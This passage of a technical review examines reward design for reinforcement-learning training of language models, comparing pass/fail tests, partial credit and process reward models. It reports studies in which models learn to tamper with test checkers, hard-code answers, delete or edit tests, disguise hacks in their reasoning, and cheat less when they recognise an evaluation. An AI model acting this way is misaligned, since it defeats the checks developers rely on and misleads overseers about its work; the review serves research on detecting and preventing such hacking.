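The share of passing programs that are correct depends on the model as well as the tests. Suppose a test suite passes 90% of correct programs and 4% of wrong ones. If 10% of a model's programs are correct, 71% of those that pass are correct. If only 1% are correct, the share falls to 19%. A binary reward is therefore least trustworthy on problems the model almost never solves, which are the problems that lead developers to add partial credit.

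Most of the improvement on these problems came from generating inputs with code. When He and colleagues used only inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 8.0% of the 7-billion-parameter model's passing programs were correct. Adding the random and category-based generators raised this to 47.7%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 55.9%.

They also trained Qwen3-4B twice with GRPO and a binary reward on the same 5,000 or so problems. Only the tests differed.

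| Training tests | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| New tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The evaluation used only 105 problems, so the gap between the two trained models is less than three problems with one try and about eight with ten tries. Wrong programs that passed may not explain the whole gap, because the TACO tests also reject many correct programs. They accepted 75% of GPT-4o's correct programs, while the new tests accepted 96%.

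In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated new tests for TACO, where about 4,000 problems had five tests or fewer. They report gains of 3 to 5% on three coding benchmarks, and warn that training on weak tests can leave a model worse than it started.

### Training on a checker that models can bypass

Weak tests reward models for mistakes that may be unintentional, whereas tampering is deliberate. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that a pass/fail reward is enough to make tampering common.

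They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard CodeContests problems, using GRPO for 500 updates. The reward combined a pass-or-fail test result with a reward for the format of the model's reasoning. The checker had known loopholes that let a program stop the test run early, defeat the output comparison, or change how failures were reported.

A second, stricter checker, which played no part in the reward, ran each program separately and compared its outputs with the expected ones. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the first checker and failed the second. A correct program that contained a trick didn't count.

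In one set of runs where the prompt described the tricks, the pass rate on the leaky checker rose for all four models, while the pass rate on the strict checker stayed near zero. Telling the models not to use the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

In another set, the prompt did not mention hacking. Instead, the models had read synthetic documents about the testing software before reinforcement learning, much as a model might read real documentation. All four again learned to hack. The two Qwen models passed the strict checker on some problems, but mainly by hard-coding test cases, a loophole that remained open after the stricter check closed three others.

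Someone reading the models' reasoning would have missed many of the hacks. In their reasoning, the Qwen models hid the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of their confirmed hacks, and the Llama and Gemma models did so in nearly all of theirs.

These runs show that a reward without partial credit can train a model to regularly use an exploit it already knows about. They are weaker evidence that a model would discover such an exploit unaided, because the researchers supplied the knowledge. The problems were also hard for models of this size, so there were few real solutions to reward instead of hacks.

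Hacking can also spread to models that never trained on the faulty checker. Hu and colleagues gave other models five reference programs, all passing solutions to other tasks written by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that hacked. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed hacks in 74% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 16%, and GPT-5.5 in only 0.2%. Almost no hacking spread when the Qwen model had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning.

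### Coding agents with access to their tests

Finished models sometimes game tests without further training. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent could read, edit and run everything in its folder, including the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents.

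The table covers the 145 problems with clear specifications and sound tests.

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Legitimate but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the tests after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

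A heuristic here is a program that works on some inputs but does not solve the general problem. One of Claude Code's programs tried every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that the answer was probably 0 for most large cases. Gabor and colleagues do not count this as outright reward hacking, since it might be the agent's best effort at a problem it can't solve. Deleting the tests afterwards may just be tidying up.

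Faulty tests made hard-coding much more common. On the nine remaining problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. One problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but for the input 1 the checker accepts only the pair (20250126, 1). A program that solves the problem as stated has almost no chance of printing that pair. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few to compare the agents. In training, however, a binary reward on such a problem would go almost entirely to hacks.

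The hidden tests were an imperfect way to catch cheating. In three cases, a heuristic written by Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the benchmark's inputs were poorly distributed. Hidden tests drawn from the same suite share its gaps. A few legitimate programs also failed a single hidden test because they missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. Language models that read the code were better than the hidden tests at spotting hacks in clear cases.

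### Training that increased hard-coding to wrong tests

Agents that revise their code after seeing a failed test face a related problem, since the test may be wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to repair programs over several turns. The reward was mainly the share of tests passed, adjusted for improvement on the previous program and for format.

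To see how the models handled bad feedback, Chen and colleagues took problems with four visible tests and swapped the expected outputs of two of them. No correct program can pass the swapped tests. They then counted the turns in which a model's program had failed a swapped test and the model changed it to pass that test and every visible test that was still correct. GPT-5 sorted the changes into types, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples.

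| Model | Hard-coded the answer | Bent the general logic | Solved a different problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 73 | 67 | 89 | 229 |
| After training | 435 | 171 | 249 | 855 |
| After training that included wrong tests | 15 | 6 | 64 | 85 |
| R1-Distill 8B before training | 9 | 26 | 25 | 61 |
| After training | 40 | 70 | 82 | 196 |
| After training that included wrong tests | 23 | 45 | 45 | 119 |

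(The totals for R1-Distill include a few cases of other types.)

Part of the increase may come from better programming, because a model has to pass the correct visible tests before a change counts. But better programming can't easily explain why hard-coding rose from 32% to 51% of Qwen's cases.

The pass-rate reward doesn't directly explain it either, because Chen and colleagues define the reward on hidden tests, where a special case for one visible input would not help. They think the models learned to follow feedback without questioning it because they saw only correct tests during training. The last round of training supports this. When the training data included wrong feedback, Qwen's cases fell to 85, and its accuracy on the altered problems rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions. Without that data, accuracy had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%.

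Whether this behaviour is reward hacking is debatable. A developer who supplies a failing test normally wants the program to pass it, so a model that reinterprets the problem to fit the test may be trying to do what the developer meant, though an "if" statement that matches one input is harder to defend.

### Current models

The newest models cheat less often in tests of this kind, though the low rates are hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives Claude Mythos Preview a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to hack. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a cheating rate of 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems, according to the AI news publication Transformer. The two tests differ, so the figures don't measure progress from one model to the other.

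OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advises reading the results alongside the remaining failures and the evidence that the model can recognise tests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments. In these runs, the model's accounts of its solutions gave numbers that differed from those in the code, though the accounts sounded honest enough that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong.

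In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The size of the effect may not be typical, because peralice expected the clearest change in this environment and the work took only a few days.

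Fable 5.2 also exploited an ordinary programming benchmark whose speed test was flawed. It did an unusual amount of work outside the timed part of the program and tuned its code to the evaluation data.

Anthropic's own figures are another reason to doubt low rates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The audits covered many kinds of behaviour, so the 43% is not a rate of concealed cheating.

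### Whether partial credit makes these exploits easier to learn

None of these experiments isolates the effect of partial credit, because Hu and colleagues used only a pass/fail reward and Chen and colleagues used only a pass rate. The closest evidence is from *Agnostics*, where models tended to hard-code the public examples when passing those alone earned credit. Beyond that, we can only reason about the effect, and the reasoning leads to different conclusions for hard-coding and tampering.

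Hard-coding should be easier to learn under a pass-rate reward. Suppose a problem has ten tests, and a rollout has an independent 5% chance of hard-coding each one. About 40% of rollouts then hard-code at least one test and can earn credit, so training can reinforce the habit and extend it test by test. The chance of hard-coding all ten is about one in ten trillion, so a binary reward would almost never reinforce the habit unless the model could find all the answers in one place, such as an open test file.

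If real attempts usually pass several tests, partial credit weakens the incentive to hardcode answers, because a program that only prints one stored answer scores below average. But the model can also add a stored answer to a real attempt as a special case, which raises the score of almost any incomplete program.

Tampering needs no such gradual path, because a program that disables the checker gets full marks under either reward. Partial credit could even slow the model's learning to tamper. Suppose one program in a group of eight tampers and the other seven fail honestly. Of those seven, four pass two of ten tests, two pass five, and one passes eight.

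| Program | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers with the tests | +2.65 | +1.89 |
| Honest, passes eight | −0.38 | +1.20 |
| Honest, passes five | −0.38 | +0.17 |
| Honest, passes two | −0.38 | −0.86 |

The binary reward reinforces only tampering, while the pass rate also reinforces the better honest attempts, so the policy can learn from those too. Tampering is still reinforced most strongly, and it would probably come to dominate if nobody fixed the checker. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar effect with prompted graders, which policies exploited only on hard problems.

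Many shortcuts also only partly work. Claude Code wrote 33 hard-coded or heuristic solutions to the 145 sound problems in *EVILGENIE*, and 26 of them failed at least one visible test. A binary reward on those tests would have rewarded only the other seven, while a pass-rate reward could also have given the 26 partial credit. However, 24 of the 26 were heuristics, so much of that credit would have gone to programs that may have been the agent's best effort.

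## Making step rewards depend on the final result

A policy can exploit tests and answer checks, but it usually exploits a trained grader sooner. Several projects therefore keep step scores but use these checks to limit or correct them.

### Two gates that open in opposite cases

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a model to write its reasoning first and a program second. (An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO.) The reward is:

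reward = format + correct + correct × reasoning score

"Format" is 1 if the response has the right layout, "correct" is 1 if the program passes every test, and a trained model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. A program that fails any test earns nothing for its reasoning, however persuasive the reasoning is.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use step scores in the opposite case. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training follows ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. If every answer is right, there is no signal. Only if every answer is wrong does the PRM score the steps. Each step then gets a value equal to its own score plus the scores of all later steps:

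*c*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*ₗₐₛₜ

The step's advantage is this value minus the mean for all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose a group has four solutions with two steps each, and the reasoning score is the average of the step scores. The table shows the advantages, leaving out the format point, which is the same for all four.

| Solution | Step scores | ReCode, A and B right | VeriGate, A and B right | ReCode, all right | VeriGate, all wrong |
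|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9 | +1.16 | +1.00 | +1.03 | +1.62, 0.00 |
| B | 0.7, 0.5 | +0.82 | +1.00 | −0.09 | +0.54, −0.72 |
| C | 0.9, 0.7 | −0.99 | −1.00 | +0.65 | +1.26, −0.36 |
| D | 0.3, 0.1 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.59 | −0.90, −1.44 |

In the two cases the table leaves out, all advantages are zero. ReCode doesn't help when every solution fails, which is the problem that led developers to add partial credit. VeriGate does, but the PRM then determines the whole update, and the group has no right answer to check the PRM's scores against.

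### What the correctness gate gained

Fan and colleagues trained a grader for reasoning without human labels. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a version with a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a missing step. The grader learned from pairs of these versions to score the better one higher. On 219 hand-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, it picked the sound one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

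Even this weak grader helped. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Before training | Tests and format only | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine code scores | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1% | 58.5% | 68.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8% | 15.1% | 20.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

The gain disappears on the hard problems, as expected of a reward that adds nothing until the model succeeds. On three math benchmarks, the same grader raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 48.0% to 51.5%. Nearly two-thirds of that gain comes from AIME 2024, where the model solved two more of 30 problems.

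Fan and colleagues also tried removing the gate and adding the reasoning score to every reward. The score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 updates while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one over the first 500 updates.

Milestone rewards can supply some of the missing signal on failed programs. Fan and colleagues combined ReCode with the four grades from *CodeRL*. After 400 updates, the combination averaged 27.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 25.3% for ReCode alone and 24.1% for the grades alone. But the score on hard problems fell from 9.7% to 6.9%.

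Counting the reasoning score only when the program passes doesn't fully protect accuracy. If an approach succeeds with probability *p* and its reasoning scores *r*, its average reward apart from format is *p*(1 + *r*). An approach that works 60% of the time with a reasoning score of 0.9 averages 1.14, while one that works 70% of the time with a score of 0.5 averages 1.05, so training favours the less reliable approach. A smaller weight on the reasoning score would reduce this effect in groups with mixed results. In groups where every program passes, GRPO's normalization would cancel out the weight, so differences in reasoning score would have the same effect however small the weight was. A wrong program that passes weak tests also earns both rewards.

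### Trusting the PRM only when everything fails

VeriGate's gate opens often. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so on 41.7%. On the harder DAPO-MATH collection, the shares were 82.9% and 79.2%.

The PRM is also less reliable on hard problems, where the method relies on it most. Agrawal, Liu and Huang compared its scores with whether the answers were correct and found reasonable agreement on MATH-500 but much less on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores.

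Even so, the gate made a large difference. The table averages the six math benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, with gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step values, no gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

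The crude product of scores does far worse than ordinary GRPO without the gate, but slightly better with it. VeriGate's more elaborate step values add about one more point.

The paper's headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative changes, which give great weight to benchmarks with low scores. In percentage points, VeriGate beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. For the smaller model, more than two-thirds of that gain comes from AMC problems, and VeriGate's lead over Dr. GRPO is only 1.2 points.

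These results also help interpret PRISM, the PRM that Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues trained to approve fewer wrong steps. The ungated scores here match their "original PRM" baseline on all six benchmarks, so both sets of scores seem to come from the same run. On GSM8K, PRISM's 42.5% is far below the 71.1% that GRPO reached with a plain answer check.

To look for reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues trained on problems the model had always failed and scored the results with a second PRM, from Math-Shepherd, that was not used in the reward.

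| Reward | Score from training PRM | Score from second PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The policy trained on the product of PRM scores had clearly learned the quirks of one PRM. VeriGate's policy had learned them less, but it did not solve more of these problems. Training on these problems did carry over to other tests. On MATH-500, the VeriGate policy scored 35.0%, compared with 20.0% for GRPO with answer checks and 36.4% for the policy trained on the product.

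VeriGate also brings back part of the problem with summed scores. When scores are positive, an early step gets a larger sum because more steps follow it. In the worked example, B's first step and C's second step both score 0.7, but their advantages are +0.54 and −0.36. If C added two filler steps scoring 0.3 each, the advantages of its original steps would rise from +1.26 and −0.36 to +1.95 and +0.57, overtaking A's. The filler steps would get −0.51 and −0.97, so training would discourage them. In a much longer run of filler, however, the early filler steps could get positive advantages.

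The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if every summed value in a group shifts by the same amount. The proof does not cover a PRM that overrates every step by 0.1, because this adds 0.1 to the last step's summed value but 1.0 to that of a step with nine steps after it.

### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

A PRM trained on sampled completions estimates the chance of a right answer after each step. That number mixes the quality of the step with how promising the solution already was. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward the change instead:

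progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

These chances come from a second model, called the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. A verifier learns to predict how often the prover succeeds. The credit for a step is the policy's own chance of success after the step, plus α times the prover's progress.

The prover has to differ from the policy, because reinforcement learning already rewards steps that improve the policy's own chances. It also can't be so weak that it fails, or so strong that it succeeds, whatever step it continues from, because progress would then be about zero.

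One way to make a prover is to give the policy *K* tries and count a success if any try is right. If the policy has a chance *q* of being right on each try, the prover's chance of success is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*.

| Policy's chance before and after a step | Progress with 1 try | With 4 tries | With 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 6% | 4 points | 14 points | 39 points |
| 30% → 50% | 20 points | 18 points | 0 points |

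Extra tries magnify progress on hard problems and hide it on easier ones. Setlur and colleagues found a similar limit in an artificial task where the model had to produce a hidden sequence of numbers. With progress rewards, the model reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, but provers that were too weak or too strong hardly helped.

The method blocks an exploit that appeared when the reward was the prover's chance of success itself. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can still solve a problem after it has been restated, so this useless step got a high score. In one example, the policy then gave 104,005 as the number of ways to choose four people from 25. The correct number is 12,650. When the reward is progress, restating the problem gets about zero because it barely changes the prover's chance of success.

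Padding earns little for the same reason. The prover's progress over a whole solution is also a telescoping sum, as in potential-based shaping, so extra lines cannot raise the total without limit.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, adding a process reward to the outcome reward. Accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with the outcome reward alone, and training reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the updates. The model trained with the process reward also solved more problems when it had up to 128 tries, whereas the outcome-trained model did worse than the untrained one at 64 tries or more. This is one of the larger gains for any process reward in mathematics.

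The count of updates leaves out the compute needed for the verifier. Its training set had more than 300,000 partial solutions with 20 completions each, or about six million completions for each base model. The policies could write at most 512 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models use.

The progress reward can still favour the wrong step. For the smaller model, the weight on progress (α) was 5, so a step with 10 points more progress for the prover can outscore one that gives the policy up to a 50-point better chance of success. This matters if the prover can use an idea that the policy cannot. The verifier also stayed fixed during training, and Setlur and colleagues do not report searching for steps whose progress it overrates.

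### Updating the grader as the policy changes

A fixed grader's mistakes persist throughout training. PRIME (2025) instead updates the grader on every batch, using the verifier's results.

It relies on a method from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which gets step scores from a model trained only on whether whole answers are right. The scorer is itself a language model. It rates a response by how much more probable the response is under the scorer than under a fixed reference model. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so each token has its own share:

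reward for a token = β × log(scorer's probability / reference model's probability)

Here β is a constant. If the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is β log 2, or about 0.69β. If the scorer's probability is half the reference model's, the reward is about −0.69β.

On MATH, such a scorer beat a strong *Math-Shepherd*-style baseline with less than 1/38 of the training data, and adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels didn't improve it further. This comparison measured the quality of the scores but didn't test whether they are safe to use as a reward.

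*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes PRIME, a training method built on the scorer. In each round, the scorer assigns token rewards to the new rollouts and is also trained on the verifier's results for those rollouts. So a trick that earns high token rewards but fails the answer check soon becomes an example of failure in the scorer's training data.

PRIME reports reaching the same training reward as an outcome-only run in about 40% of the updates and finishing 6.9% higher. It also reports that a frozen scorer became less accurate on the policy's solutions as training went on, while an updated one stayed accurate.

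Independent comparisons are less clear. *ReCode* reports an average of 48.2% on three math benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter PRIME model, and 48.0% for a model trained using GRPO with rewards for answers and format. The two models were trained on different data, so this is not a controlled comparison.

Another limitation is that each verdict covers a whole response, so the scorer can move credit from one token to another without changing the total. A useless phrase that often appears in right answers could keep a high reward. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the scorer learns to reward whatever led to it.

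### Step scores without a gate

*Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines step scores with a check of the answer, but a solution with a wrong answer can still earn credit for its steps. The method mixes rewards for format, accuracy and step quality in the ratio 1:4:3. The step-quality score is a weighted average that favours early and high-scoring steps, divided by ln(*n* + e), where *n* is the number of steps.

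The division discourages padding. If every step scores 0.8, the quality score is 0.42 for four steps and 0.31 for ten. But a single sentence with a perfect score gets 0.76. If the ratio is used as weights, that sentence earns 2.28 for quality, while the ten-step solution earns 0.94, plus 4 if its answer is right. The sentence therefore earns more on average if the ten-step solution is right less than about a third of the time.

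The weighting can also hide errors. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their weighted average is 0.89 before the division, while their plain average is 0.63 and the worst-step rule would give 0.1.

The method's stronger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 36.7% of AIME 2024 problems, up from 28.7% before training, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Training cost $38. The main results do not include a run on the same data with only the accuracy and format rewards, so they do not show how much of the gain came from step scores.

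Li, Wang and colleagues infer resistance to hacking from training curves, in which their weighting did better than using the minimum, mean or maximum score. They did not look for wrong solutions with high scores. Their grader was the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, and Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy that learned to exploit this grader when there was no answer check. Li, Wang and colleagues are also inconsistent about PRIME. They first describe it as avoiding reward hacking and later list it among methods that often show reward hacking.

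### Hints in place of step scores

A trainer can also make a hard problem easier instead of scoring failed attempts at it. *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) uses 151 math problems with three linked questions each, where the answers to the first two help with the third. During training, the prompt includes solutions to the first two questions, and the policy earns reward only for the third. At test time, the policy gets no hints.

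A language model judges whether the answer is right and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right one earns:

reward = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, rating / 4)

A right answer therefore earns between 0.7 and 1. The paper gives the lower limit as 0.6, but the lowest possible rating is 1, which makes the limit 0.7. This range is narrower than ReCode's, so good ratings cannot offset as large a drop in accuracy.

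They trained on 105 problems and tested on 46. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 14 of the 46 after training without hints, 18 with hints written by another model, o3-mini, and 21 with expert-written hints. Hints from o3-mini also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500, a larger test, from 77.8% to 84.5%.

The hints seem to matter more than the quality rating. When Tu and colleagues kept the same reward but gave each problem another problem's hints, the MATH-500 score was only 78.2%. The score was 80.8% when they gave the right hints in reverse order and without labels.

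This is a viable alternative to step scoring because it can produce right answers, and therefore a training signal, on problems that the policy would otherwise always fail. It also has no step scores to exploit. However, it needs problems with useful intermediate results, and a policy might learn to rely on hints that it won't have later, though the test scores suggest that this was not a serious problem here.

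The gate is weaker than it looks because many of the final questions ask for a proof, and a language model judges whether it is correct. A policy that gets a wrong proof past this judge receives the full reward. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong responses got a rating of 3 or more. Accuracy with expert hints was only slightly lower without the gate, at 18 of 46 problems compared with 21.

### What developers chose

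DeepSeek considered PRMs for R1 but left them out, giving three reasons in its 2025 report. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels do not scale. Finally, a trained PRM invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the system. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

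Later methods address some of these objections. PRIME scores tokens, so it doesn't require defining or labelling steps, but it still has to retrain the scorer. ReCode limits hacking without retraining, but it cannot help on problems the policy never solves. Liu and colleagues also point out in their survey that step graders often need costly training data, and that graders that write out their judgements are usually slower. They suggest lightweight or staged checks where a system must score many responses.

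Other projects covered earlier also avoided trained step graders when a program could check the result. *DeepCoder* used only a binary reward, and *SWE-MILE* (2026) used intermediate rewards that a program can measure. The main exception is proofs in ordinary prose, where *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) and *QED-Nano* (2026) had to use language models as graders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the rewards they use, so this evidence covers open models better than it covers the strongest ones.

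The table compares the methods in this section. Gains are over training on the final result, in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Method | When the extra score counts | Benefit measured | Policy size | Hacking tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode | Only for right answers | 3.6 on code, 3.5 on math | 7B | Yes, by removing the gate |
| VeriGate | Only when the whole group fails | 3.0 and 1.6 on math | 1.5B and 7B | Yes, with a second PRM |
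| Progress rewards | Always | More than 7 on math | 2B and 9B | Partly, by rewarding the prover's chance of success instead |
| PRIME | Always, with an updated scorer | 6.9% higher training reward | 7B | Partly, by freezing the scorer |
| Step-GRPO | Always | Not isolated | 1.5B | No, inferred from training curves |
| H2R | Only for answers judged right | 8.7 on 46 problems, with o3-mini's hints | 7B | Partly, by removing the gate, with a language model judging correctness |
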